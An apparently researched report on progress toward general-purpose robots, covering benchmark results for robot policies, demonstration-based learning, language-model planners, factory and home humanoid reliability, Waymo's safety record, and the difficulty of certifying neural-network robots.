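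*RoboDojo* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for two-armed robots, measured how a change of surroundings affects 30 policies. The policies were trained mostly on demonstrations from one simulated scene. They were then tested with different lighting, backgrounds and objects, and with up to 25 distracting items scattered on the table. The policy with the best overall results, Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA, scored 22.0 points out of 100 in the familiar scene and 1.6 in the altered ones. π0.5's score fell from 20.9 to 5.8.

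π0.5 had already learned from many real homes, and that didn't save it. A policy may lose breadth when its later training takes place in a single room, though the simulator's images may also have been unlike anything it had learned from. Either way, the result agrees with the finding of Lin and colleagues that demonstrations from more places help far more than repetitions in the same place.

Ai and colleagues tested the later π0.7 on 14 sequences of three to six instructions, in four kitchens and two bedrooms that were not in its training data. It followed the instructions considerably better than π0.5 did. The team also told π0.7 to put rubbish in a tub and dishes in the bin, the reverse of what robots clearing a table always did in the training recordings. Earlier models tended to ignore such an instruction and repeat what they had learned, but π0.7 could often follow it. The recordings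 also showed food being moved only from a fridge to a microwave, and to do the opposite π0.7 needed generated pictures of the intended result as well as the instruction.

### Folding shirts with different arms

π0.7's most striking transfer between robots involved a pair of UR5e industrial arms. Ai and colleagues had recorded no laundry folding with them, and most of their folding data came from smaller, lighter arms. The UR5e arms also sit at the sides of the table instead of along one edge, so copying the recorded movements would not have worked. π0.7 nevertheless folded a shirt in 80 per cent of its attempts. Operators of the small arms often tilt the gripper to pin the cloth against the table, whereas π0.7 brought the large gripper straight down, which suits the longer arms better.

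For comparison, ten of the company's most experienced operators folded shirts with the same arms by remote control. They averaged 375 hours of practice on various robots, but none had folded a shirt with this one before. They succeeded in 80.6 per cent of attempts.

The tie is weaker evidence of the policy's ability than it first appears. These were the operators' first tries, and people usually improve within an hour, while the policy's weights stay fixed. The arms were also familiar to π0.7, because its training included other tasks recorded on them. It had learned about folding too, but had never encountered folding on these arms.

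Even so, the result could help with the shortage of data. If skills recorded on cheap, light arms carry over to heavy industrial ones, companies can pool recordings from many robots and use them to train a new model of robot. Every robot in these experiments had a simple two-fingered gripper, though, and the transfer might be harder for a hand with five fingers.

### Coaching a robot through an air fryer

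Physical Intelligence had no demonstrations of a robot cooking a sweet potato in an air fryer, a task that has several stages and can take five minutes. Its researchers instead coached the π0.7 model with spoken-style instructions such as "pick up the sweet potato" and "open the air fryer". According to The Decoder, π0.7 fails when given only the overall goal but succeeds with step-by-step coaching.

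About 30 minutes of work on the wording of the instructions raised the success rate from 5 to 95 per cent, according to Machine Herald's (2026) summary of a TechCrunch report. The 5 per cent appears to come from an early experiment with poor instructions, not from a robot left to work out the task alone.

Better wording can't give a robot new movements, so π0.7 must already have been able to make the necessary ones. It lacked a good way of dividing up the task. That is a serious limitation in a machine meant to work alone, but it is easier to fix than a missing skill. Ai and colleagues used recordings of the coaching to train a copy of the model to give the instructions. On five tasks, the robot then did roughly as well without a human coach as with one, and nobody had to operate the arms to produce new data.

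Physical Intelligence and The Decoder disagree about how new the sweet potato task was. The company searched its training data and found very little relevant material. In one recording, a different robot pushes an air fryer shut. In another, from the public DROID dataset, an arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle inside. The Decoder considers the second recording very close to the sweet potato task. Physical Intelligence calls both "quite different" from what its robot did, and takes the result as a sign that the model recombines skills.

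Ai and colleagues concede that they can't be sure which tasks are new, because the collection is so large that related behaviour may appear in it under another label or as part of another job. They add that the distinction hardly matters in practice, since a user wants the potato cooked. That is a fair point about users, but it is less convincing as an answer about general physical intelligence, because a robot that depends on near matches will fail when there are none. Retraining without the air fryer recordings would settle this case, but it would be expensive.

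Sergey Levine, one of the company's founders, argues that a model's capabilities grow more than linearly with the data once it starts to combine its skills in new ways, according to Machine Herald. If a robot can follow any skill with any other, or repeat the same one, 20 skills allow 400 two-step tasks and 40 skills allow 1,600, which means doubling the skills quadruples the tasks. So far, such combinations work less well than familiar tasks. Ai and colleagues report success rates that often exceed 90 per cent on tasks in the training data, and 60 to 80 per cent on new tasks or new pairings of task and robot.

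### Learning from one demonstration

Showing a movement is often easier than describing it. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners*, published in August 2026, describes a model that can learn a new task from one demonstration. The model's input holds 30 seconds of video, sensor readings and movements. Someone performs the task once with a pair of handheld grippers, which takes 3 to 12 seconds, and puts the recording in the input. The rest of the input fills with what the robot's own sensors detect as it works. The model then continues the sequence, much as a language model given a question and its answer goes on to answer the next question. This is called in-context learning, and it doesn't change any of the model's weights.

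On ten short tasks, such as undoing zips, opening jars and taking money out of a wallet, GEN-1.5 succeeded in an average of 59 per cent of attempts after one demonstration. The company also gave the model a small amount of ordinary training, using five minutes of recordings of each task (about 50 demonstrations) and ten gradient steps, which raised the average to 83 per cent. Each step adjusts the model's weights slightly to reduce the error on a sample of the data. Earlier robot models often needed tens of thousands of steps.

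The ten steps changed the weights by less than 0.15 per cent. Generalist AI infers that the training mostly rearranges knowledge the model already has. If so, a task unlike anything in the pretraining data might take much longer to learn. The ten tasks can't test this, because they are all brief and made up of ordinary hand movements.

One of the company's examples goes further. People recorded five minutes of demonstrations in which they swept a block into a bowl with a brush. The robot was then given a dustpan, and it used the dustpan to lift the block and tip it into the bowl. The company searched descriptions of 1.9 million scenes in its pretraining data and found nothing very similar. This is a better check than Physical Intelligence could offer for the air fryer, although a search of written descriptions can miss a movement that nobody described.

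GEN-1.5 is probably the most encouraging result so far for people who expect general physical intelligence to come from scale. The company says it did not design the model for in-context learning, and that the ability appeared during eight months of pretraining on a growing collection of recordings. It compares the result to GPT-3, the 2020 language model that made learning from a few examples a standard ability. The comparison supports the claim that computing power and efficient deep learning are enough, if the claim allows for spending on more data. It doesn't support the idea that computing power is enough with today's data, because GEN-1.5 was trained with more recordings as well as more computation, and its architecture also changed.

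Manifold AI reports a similar result for its model WorldScape Policy 2.5, which also learns from a single human demonstration. The model succeeded in 66 per cent of attempts at unfamiliar tasks, compared with 28 per cent for an ordinary VLA. On familiar tasks the rates were 88 and 62 per cent, so success fell less on new tasks for the model that could watch a demonstration. These are the company's own figures, as reported by the Chinese news site 环球网 in *Manifold AI流形空间登顶RoboDojo主榜 物理AI加速走向产线* (2026).

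GEN-1.5 can take in only 30 seconds of input, which limits how long a demonstration can be. A 12-second demonstration leaves 18 seconds for the robot's own observations, and a recording of a five-minute task would be ten times the limit. Users can partly overcome this by combining short demonstrations. When given one recording of unzipping a pencil pouch and another of taking money out of it, the robot did both in turn and supplied the movements in between.

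### Holson's harder chores

An eight-year-old could do most of the tasks in Holson's first set, the "Humanoid Olympics", and three of them consist of opening doors. Physical Intelligence's average success rate of 52 per cent came from a policy with extra training for each chore, including 176 successful demonstrations of turning a sock inside out, according to Understanding AI. The robot also took four to ten times as long as a person on almost every task. If it could try again after each failure, and failed attempts took as long as successful ones, it would take on average about 8 to 19 times as long as a person to finish.

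The need for separate training has since shrunk. Ai and colleagues gave π0.7 some of the same chores, such as making a peanut butter sandwich and driving through a door. It did nearly as well as the policies the company had trained for one chore each. This shows that one network can hold many skills without becoming much worse at each, but it isn't evidence about new tasks, because the chores were in π0.7's training data.

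In January 2026 Holson published a second set of tasks, including making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. More than seven months later, Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any of them. Companies may not have tried, because a public challenge earns them no revenue. Several of the tasks are also hard for reasons that have little to do with generality. To catch an egg, for example, a robot has to be fast and gentle at once.

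Two of the new chores, taking out a household's rubbish and frying an egg sunny side up, are included because they are long. Neither takes more than five minutes, but people do jobs that last for hours, such as rebuilding an engine.

### Tasks held back from training

A weakness of both Holson's challenges and the companies' own trials is that each company decides what to attempt and what to publish. RoboDojo gives every policy the same tasks and demonstrations. It has 42 simulated tasks in five categories, and the organisers give each category equal weight in the average. The table shows the best success rate in each category in July 2026 and the rate for experts who operated the same simulated arms with virtual-reality equipment.

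| Category | Best policy | Human operators |
|---|---|---|
| Generalisation (half the attempts in altered scenes) | 9.3% | 87.8% |
| Precision | 12.0% | 64.0% |
| Long sequences of steps | 14.9% | 74.3% |
| Memory | 12.1% | 74.3% |
| New instructions | 1.7% | 79.8% |

Four policies share the first places, and the highest average among them was 8.8 per cent, compared with 76.0 per cent for people. The simulator's imperfections can't explain much of that difference, since they affected the people too.

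The last row is the most informative about generality. The organisers left those eight tasks out of the training data but included the skills they require. For example, a robot that had learned to grasp during other tasks might have to pick up something it had never been told to pick up. These tasks test the recombination that Levine describes, and it almost never worked.

However, the 30 policies had learned to control the simulated arms from only about 20 hours of recordings, and they did not include π0.7 or GEN-1.5. RoboDojo is therefore good evidence that widely available models don't yet recombine skills after a modest amount of training, but it can't refute companies' claims about newer models that it didn't test.

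Chen and colleagues also tested ten policies on 18 tasks with real robot arms, such as hanging up mugs, packing a backpack and putting the cap on a pen. π0.5 had the highest success rate, 12.8 per cent, while human operators succeeded every time. With points for partial progress, π0.5 scored 22.9 out of 100, so it often got part of the way through a task. Many of the failures happened between one step and the next. In simulation, for instance, policies that had failed to line up a key still pushed it towards the lock.

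The simulated results improved quickly. 环球网 reports that Manifold AI's model led the list with 36.05 by 1 December 2026. The article calls this number both points and a success rate, but RoboDojo records the two separately. It is 2.8 times July's best score if it means points, and 4.1 times July's best success rate if it means completed tasks. In the memory category, the model completed 62 per cent of attempts, not far below the human operators. If the organisers still weight the categories equally, its average for the other four is about 29.

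An improvement of that size in five months is evidence against treating July's figures as a lasting limit. However, scores also tend to rise like this when many teams work on one published set of tasks. The organisers try to prevent overfitting by checking official entries on hidden layouts, but those layouts are of the same tasks.

### A language model at the controls

Some people expect general ability to come from language models instead. These models can already plan, follow unusual instructions and recover from mistakes in software, so a robot may only need to be connected to one. Astra, OpenAI's leading model in late 2026, was not designed for physical work, yet it can teach itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge when connected to a robot arm and a camera, according to The Economist's article in the Hindustan Times. Painting suits such a model because the canvas stays still, there is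 no time limit on each stroke, and the camera shows every mistake.

Nie, Liu and Wang (2026), in *Teach and Grow*, tried a more systematic version at Shanghai Jiao Tong University. They gave Astra a set of tools that it could call as a programmer calls functions, for measuring distances, finding a grasp, checking for collisions and moving the arm. Handling a new task then works as follows:

1. A person provides a few successful demonstrations.
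2. Astra compares them and works out the subgoals they have in common, such as "the container is in the gripper".
3. For each subgoal, it writes a reusable procedure that says when it applies, how to carry it out and how to check the result.
4. At work, it carries out one procedure at a time, with positions measured in the present scene.
5. After each procedure, it checks what changed and then continues, looks again, repairs the plan or asks for another demonstration.

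The system's weights never change. It succeeded in 99.9 per cent of attempts on LIBERO, the simulated tabletop benchmark, but several ordinary policies already exceed 98 per cent there. Its 92.4 per cent on LIBERO-Plus, which disturbs the same tasks in seven ways, is more impressive. The best policy in the *ScaleVLA* study scored only 45 per cent on LIBERO tasks with changed objects or surroundings, though the changes may not have been equally severe.

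Nie and colleagues also let Astra work without demonstrations. It completed some tasks, but not reliably enough for them to keep the results. They warn that unguided trial and error on a real robot can be dangerous. Anthropic's general models also had only limited success at controlling robots directly.

So general intelligence in software carries over to a body, but unevenly. In the Shanghai system, Astra orders the steps, checks the work and fixes errors, while separate robotics software produces the movements and handles contact. Tabletop tasks with rigid objects need little more than a good grasp and a clear path, which such software can calculate. Turning a shirt sleeve inside out has no comparably simple method, and even a better planner would still need a policy that could do it.

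### One model to plan and another to move

Many roboticists regard this as a sensible division of labour. Theophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, told Understanding AI that robot companies should build skills that take five to ten minutes to perform, and that he expects general AI companies to solve long-term planning. Alex Gajewski, a co-founder of the robotics laboratory Pantograph, told The Economist that a robot that could reliably perform dexterous acts would already have access to the intelligence needed to chain them together. He expects that in less than two years this will produce a robot that can assemble copies of itself.

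If they are right, the language-model industry is already solving a large part of the problem. Language models improve with computing power whether or not anybody builds robots, and robot makers would never need to record a three-hour job from beginning to end. The claim that computing power is enough would still depend on the short skills. Gajewski's prediction also depends on them, since it starts from reliable dexterity, which RoboDojo's entrants don't have.

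Understanding AI objects that people often change their plans because of something they learn while working, and that a system that separates planning from execution may adapt less well. Someone putting up a shelf, for example, might notice that the drill goes in too easily and the plaster crumbles, and decide to use a different wall. If a robot's policy reports only that drilling failed, the planner may well order another hole beside the first. A photograph of the crumbling plaster would help, but if the only warning was how little the wall resisted the drill, the planner would also need the force readings.

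The objection is strong against a planner that writes a list and leaves the rest to the policy, but recent systems can change the plan between steps. In the Shanghai system, Astra checks the result of each procedure before choosing the next. The copy of π0.7 that gives instructions receives the robot's latest observations along with the task and its own earlier instructions. A planner that checked whether the key was aligned would have stopped the robot from pushing a misaligned key at the lock.

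Changes within a step are harder to handle. What the policy detects during a movement reaches the planner only if an engineer has built a way to send it, and consulting a large model mid-movement takes time. A single network for planning and movement would avoid the first problem, but engineers would have to train it on long jobs, which separating the two is meant to avoid.

### Fifteen minutes of memory

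A robot on a long job needs a record of what it has already done. π0.7 uses six past images from each camera, which cover only about six seconds. Covering 15 minutes at the same rate would require 900 images per camera, and the extra computation would slow every decision.

Physical Intelligence's method, Multi-Scale Embodied Memory, stores recent moments as images and older ones as text. This lets a model handle tasks longer than ten minutes, and Understanding AI puts the limit at about 15 minutes. A sentence such as "the left cupboard is empty" takes up far less room than the images it replaces. But a note preserves only the details the model selected. If a later step depends on how stiff the cupboard's hinge is, and the note doesn't mention it, the robot has to open the door again.

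This method no longer requires separate training for each task. Ai and colleagues found that π0.7 matched or outperformed earlier models that the company had trained for particular memory tasks.

RoboDojo's memory tasks are short but can't be done from the current image alone. In one, an object passes on a conveyor belt and disappears, and the robot must later pick out a matching one. In another, the robot watches a second arm put objects into a basket and has to repeat the order. A policy called EventVLA, which has a store for important past moments, succeeded in only 4.8 per cent of attempts in July. Chen and colleagues watched recordings of its failures and concluded that many came from clumsy handling or the wrong next step, not from forgetting, which limits how much a better memory alone could help.

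More computing power should help with long tasks because it lets a model process a longer history. It's less clear how far back a robot needs to remember. A person renovating a kitchen remembers on Thursday which pipe they capped on Monday. A robot could keep such facts in a text file, as software agents do, but deciding which facts to write down may be harder than storing them.

### Learning after the robot is sold

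Unlike new workers, most robots don't get better at a job by doing it, because their weights stop changing when training ends. This is one of Paolo and colleagues' main complaints about present AI. A robot that fumbles a particular drawer on its first day will fumble it the same way a year later unless its maker sends an update.

Such updates work. Physical Intelligence developed a training method that uses reinforcement learning to improve a policy's speed and success rate on real tasks. The company then added recordings of those improved policies, including failures, to the training data for π0.7. A version that Ai and colleagues trained without recordings of earlier policies did worse on every task they compared, especially in successes per hour. Robots can therefore learn from experience, but the company does the training and the robots get the results in the next version.

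Nie and colleagues call the burden of this cycle a "retraining tax". To correct one failure, such as a bowl that keeps slipping, engineers have to collect data, adjust weights that also serve every other skill, and then check that nothing else has become worse. Their system avoids this by storing what it learns outside the network. Procedures that pass a check go into a library, and a separate file records past failures and their fixes. A person can read both and delete a bad entry.

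They propose that the error on related future tasks will fall as the robot gains experience, according to

error = *E* + *A* × *X*^(−α)

where *X* is the amount of past experience that the robot can still find and use, *E* is a minimum that experience can't reduce, and *A* and α are constants. This has the same form as the scaling laws for training data, except that the robot would supply the data by working. It is a hypothesis, and the value of α would decide whether a robot becomes noticeably better in a week or in ten years.

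GEN-1.5 can learn on the job in two other ways. When it is given a demonstration in its input, the robot can use the skill at once, but only while the demonstration stays there. Training the model for ten gradient steps has a longer-lasting effect and needs little computation, so an owner could in principle teach a robot a task in the morning and have it do the task that afternoon. But Generalist AI found that each task moves the weights in a different direction. Its results are for one task at a time, so they don't show what happens to the first skill after the robot has been taught fifty more.

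The Shanghai library avoids this problem because adding an entry doesn't change the others. But it can't improve the movements themselves. Suppose a robot keeps crushing eggs as it cracks them. It can record that this happened and that a lighter grip worked better, but if none of its software can make a quick, light tap, no library entry will supply one. An experienced cook taps an egg better than a beginner does, but probably couldn't write down the difference.

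## Reliability outside the laboratory

A robot does a task reliably if it succeeds over many attempts, in conditions nobody arranged for it, at a useful speed and without hurting anyone. A video of a robot cracking an egg shows only that it succeeded at least once, and viewers can't tell how many earlier attempts failed. TechTarget's *Humanoid robots not quite ready for primetime* points out that demonstrations show peak performance, not repeatability. The difference matters for general physical intelligence because most people wouldn't consider an adult who breaks every tenth plate able to wash dishes.

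### How small failure rates add up

Suppose a robot succeeds at 99 per cent of the steps in a job. If failures at different steps are independent of each other, and any one of them ruins the job, the chance of finishing *n* steps is

0.99ⁿ

If a robot has a 99 per cent chance of success at each step, independently of the others, it has about a 37 per cent chance of completing 100 steps without a failure. Clearing up after a dinner for twelve could easily take 100 steps, because the robot has to pick up and put down every plate, glass and fork. To finish such a job nine times in ten, it would need about a 99.9 per cent chance of success at each step.

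Short tasks have the same problem when a robot repeats them all day. A robot that makes one attempt a minute makes 480 in an eight-hour shift, and with a 99 per cent success rate it fails about five times. That may be acceptable if a worker can fix each failure in two minutes, but not if each one stops a production line.

The calculation for long jobs is too pessimistic about a robot that notices its mistakes. Let *p* be the chance that an attempt at a step succeeds, and *q* the chance that the robot notices a failure and is able to try again. If it tries again once, the chance that the step stays undone is

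(1 − *p*) × (1 − *q* × *p*)

With *p* at 99 per cent and *q* at 90 per cent, this comes to about 0.11 per cent, and the chance of finishing 100 steps rises from 37 to 90 per cent, even though the individual movements are no more skilful.

When a robot retries a failed task, it may fail again for the same reason. If glare hides a handle from the camera, the robot will probably miss it again unless it looks from somewhere else. Some failures, such as dropping and breaking a glass, can't be fixed by trying again. According to Understanding AI, current models aren't yet reliable enough to carry out tens or hundreds of different subtasks in a row.

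### GEN-1 and the 99 per cent mark

The best published success rates for a general robot model come from Generalist AI, which announced GEN-1 on 2 April 2026, according to The Robot Report's *Generalist introduces GEN-1 general-purpose model for physical AI* (2026). The company gives rates for three tasks and compares them with those of GEN-0 and of a network without pretraining.

| Task | No pretraining | GEN-0 | GEN-1 | Successes in a row shown for GEN-1 |
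|---|---|---|---|---|
| Servicing robot vacuum cleaners | 2% | 50% | 99% | Over 200 |
| Folding boxes | 13% | 81% | 99% | 200 |
| Packing phones | 42% | 62% | 99% | Over 100 |

The company also shows GEN-1 packing blocks more than 1,800 times in a row, folding 86 T-shirts, and sorting car parts into kits for over an hour, all without help. GEN-1 folds a box in about 12 seconds, compared with about 34 for earlier models.

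Each result took about one hour of robot data. GEN-0 had needed more than 550 hours of task-specific demonstrations to reach its highest success rates, which were on other tasks. People collected the half a million hours of pretraining data with cheap wearable devices, so the data contain no robot recordings. If other companies can repeat this, the shortage of teleoperated data matters much less than most of the industry assumes.

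Generalist AI doesn't say how many attempts are behind each 99 per cent figure, but its unbroken runs of successes can be used to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. A run of *n* successes rules out, with 95 per cent confidence, a failure rate above roughly 3 ÷ *n*. That limit is 1.5 per cent for the boxes, 3 per cent for the phones and 0.17 per cent for the blocks. These limits hold only if the company didn't pick its best run out of several.

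GEN-1 also recovers from some mistakes. When something knocks a washer out of position in its grip, the robot may put the washer down and pick it up again, push it partly into a slot to turn it, or use its other hand. The company says these behaviours are well outside the training data. It doesn't measure how often they work, so it is unclear how much of the 99 per cent is due to recovery.

The company acknowledges that some tasks it tried didn't reach 99 per cent, and that some jobs would require higher success rates or speeds. It also warns that improvisation can be a liability, since a robot may do something its owner doesn't want, such as reaching for a falling object. All six jobs are also repetitive, and the robot had an hour of data for each one. The company's later GEN-1.5 succeeded in only 59 per cent of attempts when given a single demonstration of a new task.

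### Robots in factories and warehouses

Robots with paying customers do simpler work. Digit, a two-legged robot from the American company Agility Robotics, carries plastic containers between workstations in a Georgia warehouse run by the logistics company GXO. Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5* reports that it has moved more than 100,000 since 2024, and that Agility puts its accuracy at about 98 per cent. If accuracy means the share of containers moved without a mistake, Digit has mishandled about 2,000.

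Other companies report similar rates. In March 2026, two humanoids at Xiaomi's car factory in Beijing fitted nuts for three hours and completed 90.2 per cent of the work, within the 76 seconds the line allows per car. Xiaomi's president called them "interns", according to Futurism's *Xiaomi Now Using Humanoid Robots to Assemble Electric Cars*. CHIP's *Robot awansował z praktykanta. Tylko jeden punkt dzieli robota Xiaomi od człowieka* (2026) reports that by July the rate was 98 per cent, against about 99 for people. Failures had fallen almost fivefold in four months. But this reliability evidently didn't carry over in full to two newly added jobs, sorting console panels and folding empty containers, at which the robots succeeded 90 per cent of the time.

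A wheeled robot from the British company Humanoid moved 60 containers an hour at a Siemens factory in Germany, according to Verdict's *Siemens trials Nvidia-powered humanoid robot for factory logistics*. It worked for more than eight hours with a success rate above 90 per cent. At that pace, the robot would make 480 moves in an eight-hour shift, and a 90 per cent success rate would mean 48 failures.

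Most of these robots are slow. In a Chinese bearing factory, Kuavo humanoids take 35 to 40 seconds to load a part, while a skilled worker takes about 15, according to City News Service's *New Labor Clocks In*. Jacobs reports in *These humanoid robots can only work half as fast as humans* that UBTech, another Chinese maker, says its Walker S2 is 30 to 50 per cent as productive as a human worker. Longer hours can make up for slowness, because a robot that takes 37.5 seconds per part and works 20 hours a day loads as many parts as a person who takes 15 seconds and works eight hours.

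So far, however, few humanoids work such hours. The roughly 15 Kuavo robots worked around 1,000 hours in total in a year, or fewer than nine shifts each. Figure's humanoid at a BMW plant in South Carolina worked more than 1,250 hours in eleven months. It loaded 90,000 metal parts, about one every 50 seconds, but this was its only task, and others prepared and supervised the area where it worked, according to Centrum.cz's *Humanoidi v autofabrikách zatím prohrávají s lidmi*.

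Factories are also harder for robots than laboratories. City News Service reports that the Kuavo team could reach success rates above 95 per cent in the laboratory, but had to keep adding data because of oil on the factory floor, changing light and people walking past. Its robots needed about 15,000 rounds of grasping practice before they could hold the parts steadily. The Galbot robot in the pharmaceutical warehouse was similarly limited because it needed training for every new product.

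None of these companies appears to have published independently measured uptime or intervention rates. Uptime is the share of scheduled hours in which a robot works, and an intervention is any time a person has to help. Agility's software records availability and the average time between incidents, so the company presumably knows both. KultureGeek's *Digit* notes that Agility's announcement of two more GXO sites gives neither the number of robots nor the expected productivity. CHIP could not establish how often people had to help Xiaomi's robots.

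A 98 per cent success rate is hard to interpret without an intervention rate. The robot may have succeeded on its own, or a worker may have straightened the parts before each attempt. In October 2026 the Chinese maker AGIBOT proposed a measure that multiplies the number of active robots by their autonomous hours and by their output relative to a benchmark, according to PYMNTS's *Humanoid Robot Makers Track Output but Not Payback*. This would help a little because it excludes hours of remote control, but a company could still raise its score by adding more unreliable robots.

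### NEO and its remote operators

General physical intelligence, by definition, must work in unprepared places, and homes are closer to that condition than factories are. NEO, a home humanoid from 1X, costs about $20,000, and 1X (2026) planned to deliver the first ones to customers in 2026. It carries NVIDIA's Thor, the computer whose peak speed matches mid-range estimates for the human brain.

The first owners of 1X's robot will get a machine that can do only basic chores on its own. BGR's *Your Future Robot Companion Might Actually Be A Human Stranger* gives the example of opening a door and says that tasks longer than about 30 seconds are probably too much for it. For other work, the owner books a session in which a 1X employee controls the robot through a virtual-reality headset. 1X uses data from these sessions for training unless the owner declines to share it.

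A powerful onboard computer hasn't made NEO autonomous, which counts against the most ambitious reading of the claim. Its current software isn't the only limit. SMARTmania's *Žehlení, zalévání i úklid* reports that in an early press test, NEO took more than a minute to fetch water from a fridge and two minutes to fold one garment, and nearly fell while closing a dishwasher. A person was controlling it throughout, so much of the slowness must have come from the body, the hands or the remote controls.

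### How long self-driving cars took

Driverless taxis are the longest test so far of whether computing, simulation and data can produce reliable physical behaviour. Google began the project that became Waymo in 2009 and opened rides with no human driver to the public in Phoenix in October 2020. Waymo was giving 10,000 rides a week by May 2023 and 250,000 by April 2025, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*.

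Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a human driver by the end of September 2025, according to CleanTechnica's *Waymo Safety Hub Update Features Data From 127 Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2025). By June 2026 the total had reached 271 million, more than half of it driven in the previous nine months.

Waymo publishes crash rates for its cars in Phoenix, the San Francisco Bay Area, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta, and compares them with estimates for human drivers in the same areas.

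| Crashes per million miles | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 |
| Any reported injury | 0.67 | 3.77 |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 |

These are the company's own calculations, and they depend on adjustments. For example, Waymo raises the human injury rate because people don't report about a third of injury crashes to the police. An independent study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, found a smaller but still large advantage. Over about 50 million miles, Waymo's cars had 1.28 crashes of the kind a person would normally report per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's rate was 76 per cent lower than the human one in Phoenix and 35 per cent lower in San Francisco. In Austin,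 where the sample was small, it was 4 per cent higher, as ConsumerAffairs' *Waymo driverless cars crash less often than human drivers, IIHS study finds* reports.

Even this record covers limited conditions. The cars drive only on urban roads that Waymo has mapped in advance, according to Quartz (2026). *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans* reports that Waymo paused its freeway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites. Crash rates also don't measure how often a car gets stuck or needs help from staff.

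### Half a million hours of driving

Waymo's researchers have also studied how driving models improve with scale, using 447,000 hours of driving by human safety drivers (Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues, 2025, *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*). Their model receives five seconds of recent history, including the road layout, the traffic lights and the positions of nearby road users. It predicts the next eleven seconds of movement for up to eight road users, including the Waymo car. Like some robot policies, it outputs movements as tokens from a fixed vocabulary.

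The model's error fell as a power law with training computation. Larger models also drove better in simulation, where their own mistakes affect what happens next. This result was useful because many researchers had doubted that predicting recorded driving well leads to driving well. For the same training computation, the best driving model was about a fiftieth the size of the best language model. Baniodeh and colleagues suggest that driving may need more data relative to model size because rare situations matter so much. A small model fits more easily on a car's onboard computer.

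A second study, *What Probing Reveals about Autonomous Driving* (2026), suggests that the gains may run out sooner for some models. Models that learned from recorded driving improved steadily in simulation up to about 20,000 training scenes, then approached a plateau. That experiment was far smaller than Waymo's.

Neither study explains Waymo's safety record, because both tested models in simulation, on scenes that other software had already interpreted. A real taxi also depends on its sensors, its maps and many years of engineering. Self-driving cars therefore fit the cautious reading of the claim better than the ambitious one. Computing power and deep learning produced one skill, driving, with the help of a great deal of data and other engineering.

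### What carries over to robots that touch things

GEN-1 was trained on half a million hours of data, about as much as Waymo's researchers used for driving alone. GEN-1's data covers millions of activities, so each gets well under an hour on average. Household skills overlap, so a robot that has learned to grip a cup has already learned part of what it needs to grip a jar. If every household skill instead needed as much data as driving, a general robot would be very far off.

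Driving is easier than housework in one basic respect, because a car should touch nothing except the road. A simulated car can practise avoiding a cyclist without an accurate model of a collision. A robot washing up is in contact with something almost all the time, and contact is what physics engines model worst. Driving data is also easier to collect. Cars need only a few controls, which every human driver already uses, so a car can record its own driver's actions and observe how others drive. A robot that watches a person scrub a pan gets less complete data, because it can't see how hard she presses.

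Household robots face an easier problem in other respects. A driving mistake at speed can kill someone, so a driverless taxi service has to be extremely reliable before it can offer its first ride. A robot that drops a sock can pick it up again, and the failed attempt may be useful training data. Companies could therefore sell robots for harmless chores at success rates that would be unacceptable in a car. Eleven years from the start of a project to the first public service is too long an estimate for folding laundry, though it may be too short for lifting an elderly person out of a bath.

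Stopping safely is also harder for some robots. A driverless taxi in trouble can usually pull over, but a humanoid carrying a pan of hot oil has no equally safe option.

### Certifying a network nobody can fully predict

Safety engineers traditionally list the ways a machine can fail and show that each is harmless or very rare. This is difficult with a neural network, because nobody can work out its behaviour from its billions of weights. John Black of Brain Corp, whose robots clean floors and check shelves, told NDTV that VLAs and world models are "nowhere close" to the required safety levels because they are non-deterministic black boxes. He has an interest in this view, since his company sells robots for very specific tasks, but the difficulty is real.

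Randomness is a smaller obstacle to reliability than untested images. A policy that uses flow matching starts from random numbers, and an engineer could make it repeatable by always starting from the same ones. It would then respond identically to identical images, but a robot almost never receives exactly the same image twice. The engineer would still need to know how the policy will respond to images that nobody has tested.

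Agility Robotics keeps generative AI away from the safety functions, according to Begeek's *Agility Robotics défie Tesla avec son hub géant à Fremont*. Digit 4 works in areas without people. Its successor, Digit 5, has a separate safety controller that responds when someone comes too close, according to the company's *Agility Unveils Digit 5 Humanoid Robot Built for Cooperatively Safe Work*. The robot can then move away, stop or sit down, which reduces the danger of a fall.

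A controller of this kind can use simple rules. Suppose a person and a robot move towards each other, the person at 1.6 metres per second and the robot at 1 metre per second. The robot takes 0.2 seconds to detect the person and another 0.5 seconds to brake to a stop. In that time the person covers 1.12 metres and the robot 0.45, so the robot must start to respond when they are at least 1.57 metres apart. Halving the detection time would reduce this to 1.31 metres. Faster processors therefore help, but the person and robot cover most of the distance while the robot is braking.

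Even with the separate controller, Digit 5's safety still depends partly on learned software, because the robot uses AI to detect people. But detecting a person is a much narrower task than tidying a kitchen, and engineers can test it on huge numbers of recordings. The approach suits a warehouse better than a home. A robot that helps someone put on a coat can't keep its distance, and a rule about distance won't stop a robot from putting a hot pan where a toddler can reach it.

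Safety rules for humanoids are still being written. Agility is helping to draft a North American technical report on robots that have to balance, and ISO 25785-1, which would be the first international safety standard for humanoids. The company says its robot Digit was the first humanoid to pass an independent safety evaluation on a customer's production line. *The people building humanoid robots say the hype is running ahead*, by Jacobs, cites an estimate by Ani Kelkar, a partner at McKinsey, that about $20 of every $100 now spent on deploying robots pays for the machine and the other $80 pays for safety systems.

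More computing power can make a network more accurate, run a second network to check the first, and simulate millions of dangerous situations. It can't show that the simulated situations match the real ones, so some of the evidence has to come from real operation. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a robot seriously injures someone less than once in a million hours, a company would need about three million hours without a serious injury. Digit has run for 65,000 hours. Even if it has never seriously injured anyone, that record would rule out only rates above about one serious injury in 22,000 hours. It would also be little evidence of Digit's safety beside people, since Digit has mostly worked away from them.

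A large fleet could collect the evidence quickly. 1X says it can build ten thousand robots in a year, and that many robots working eight hours a day would accumulate three million hours in 38 days. But the people around them would be exposed to the risk the company was trying to measure, and a major change to the network's weights could make much of the evidence out of date.

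## What forecasters expect and why they differ

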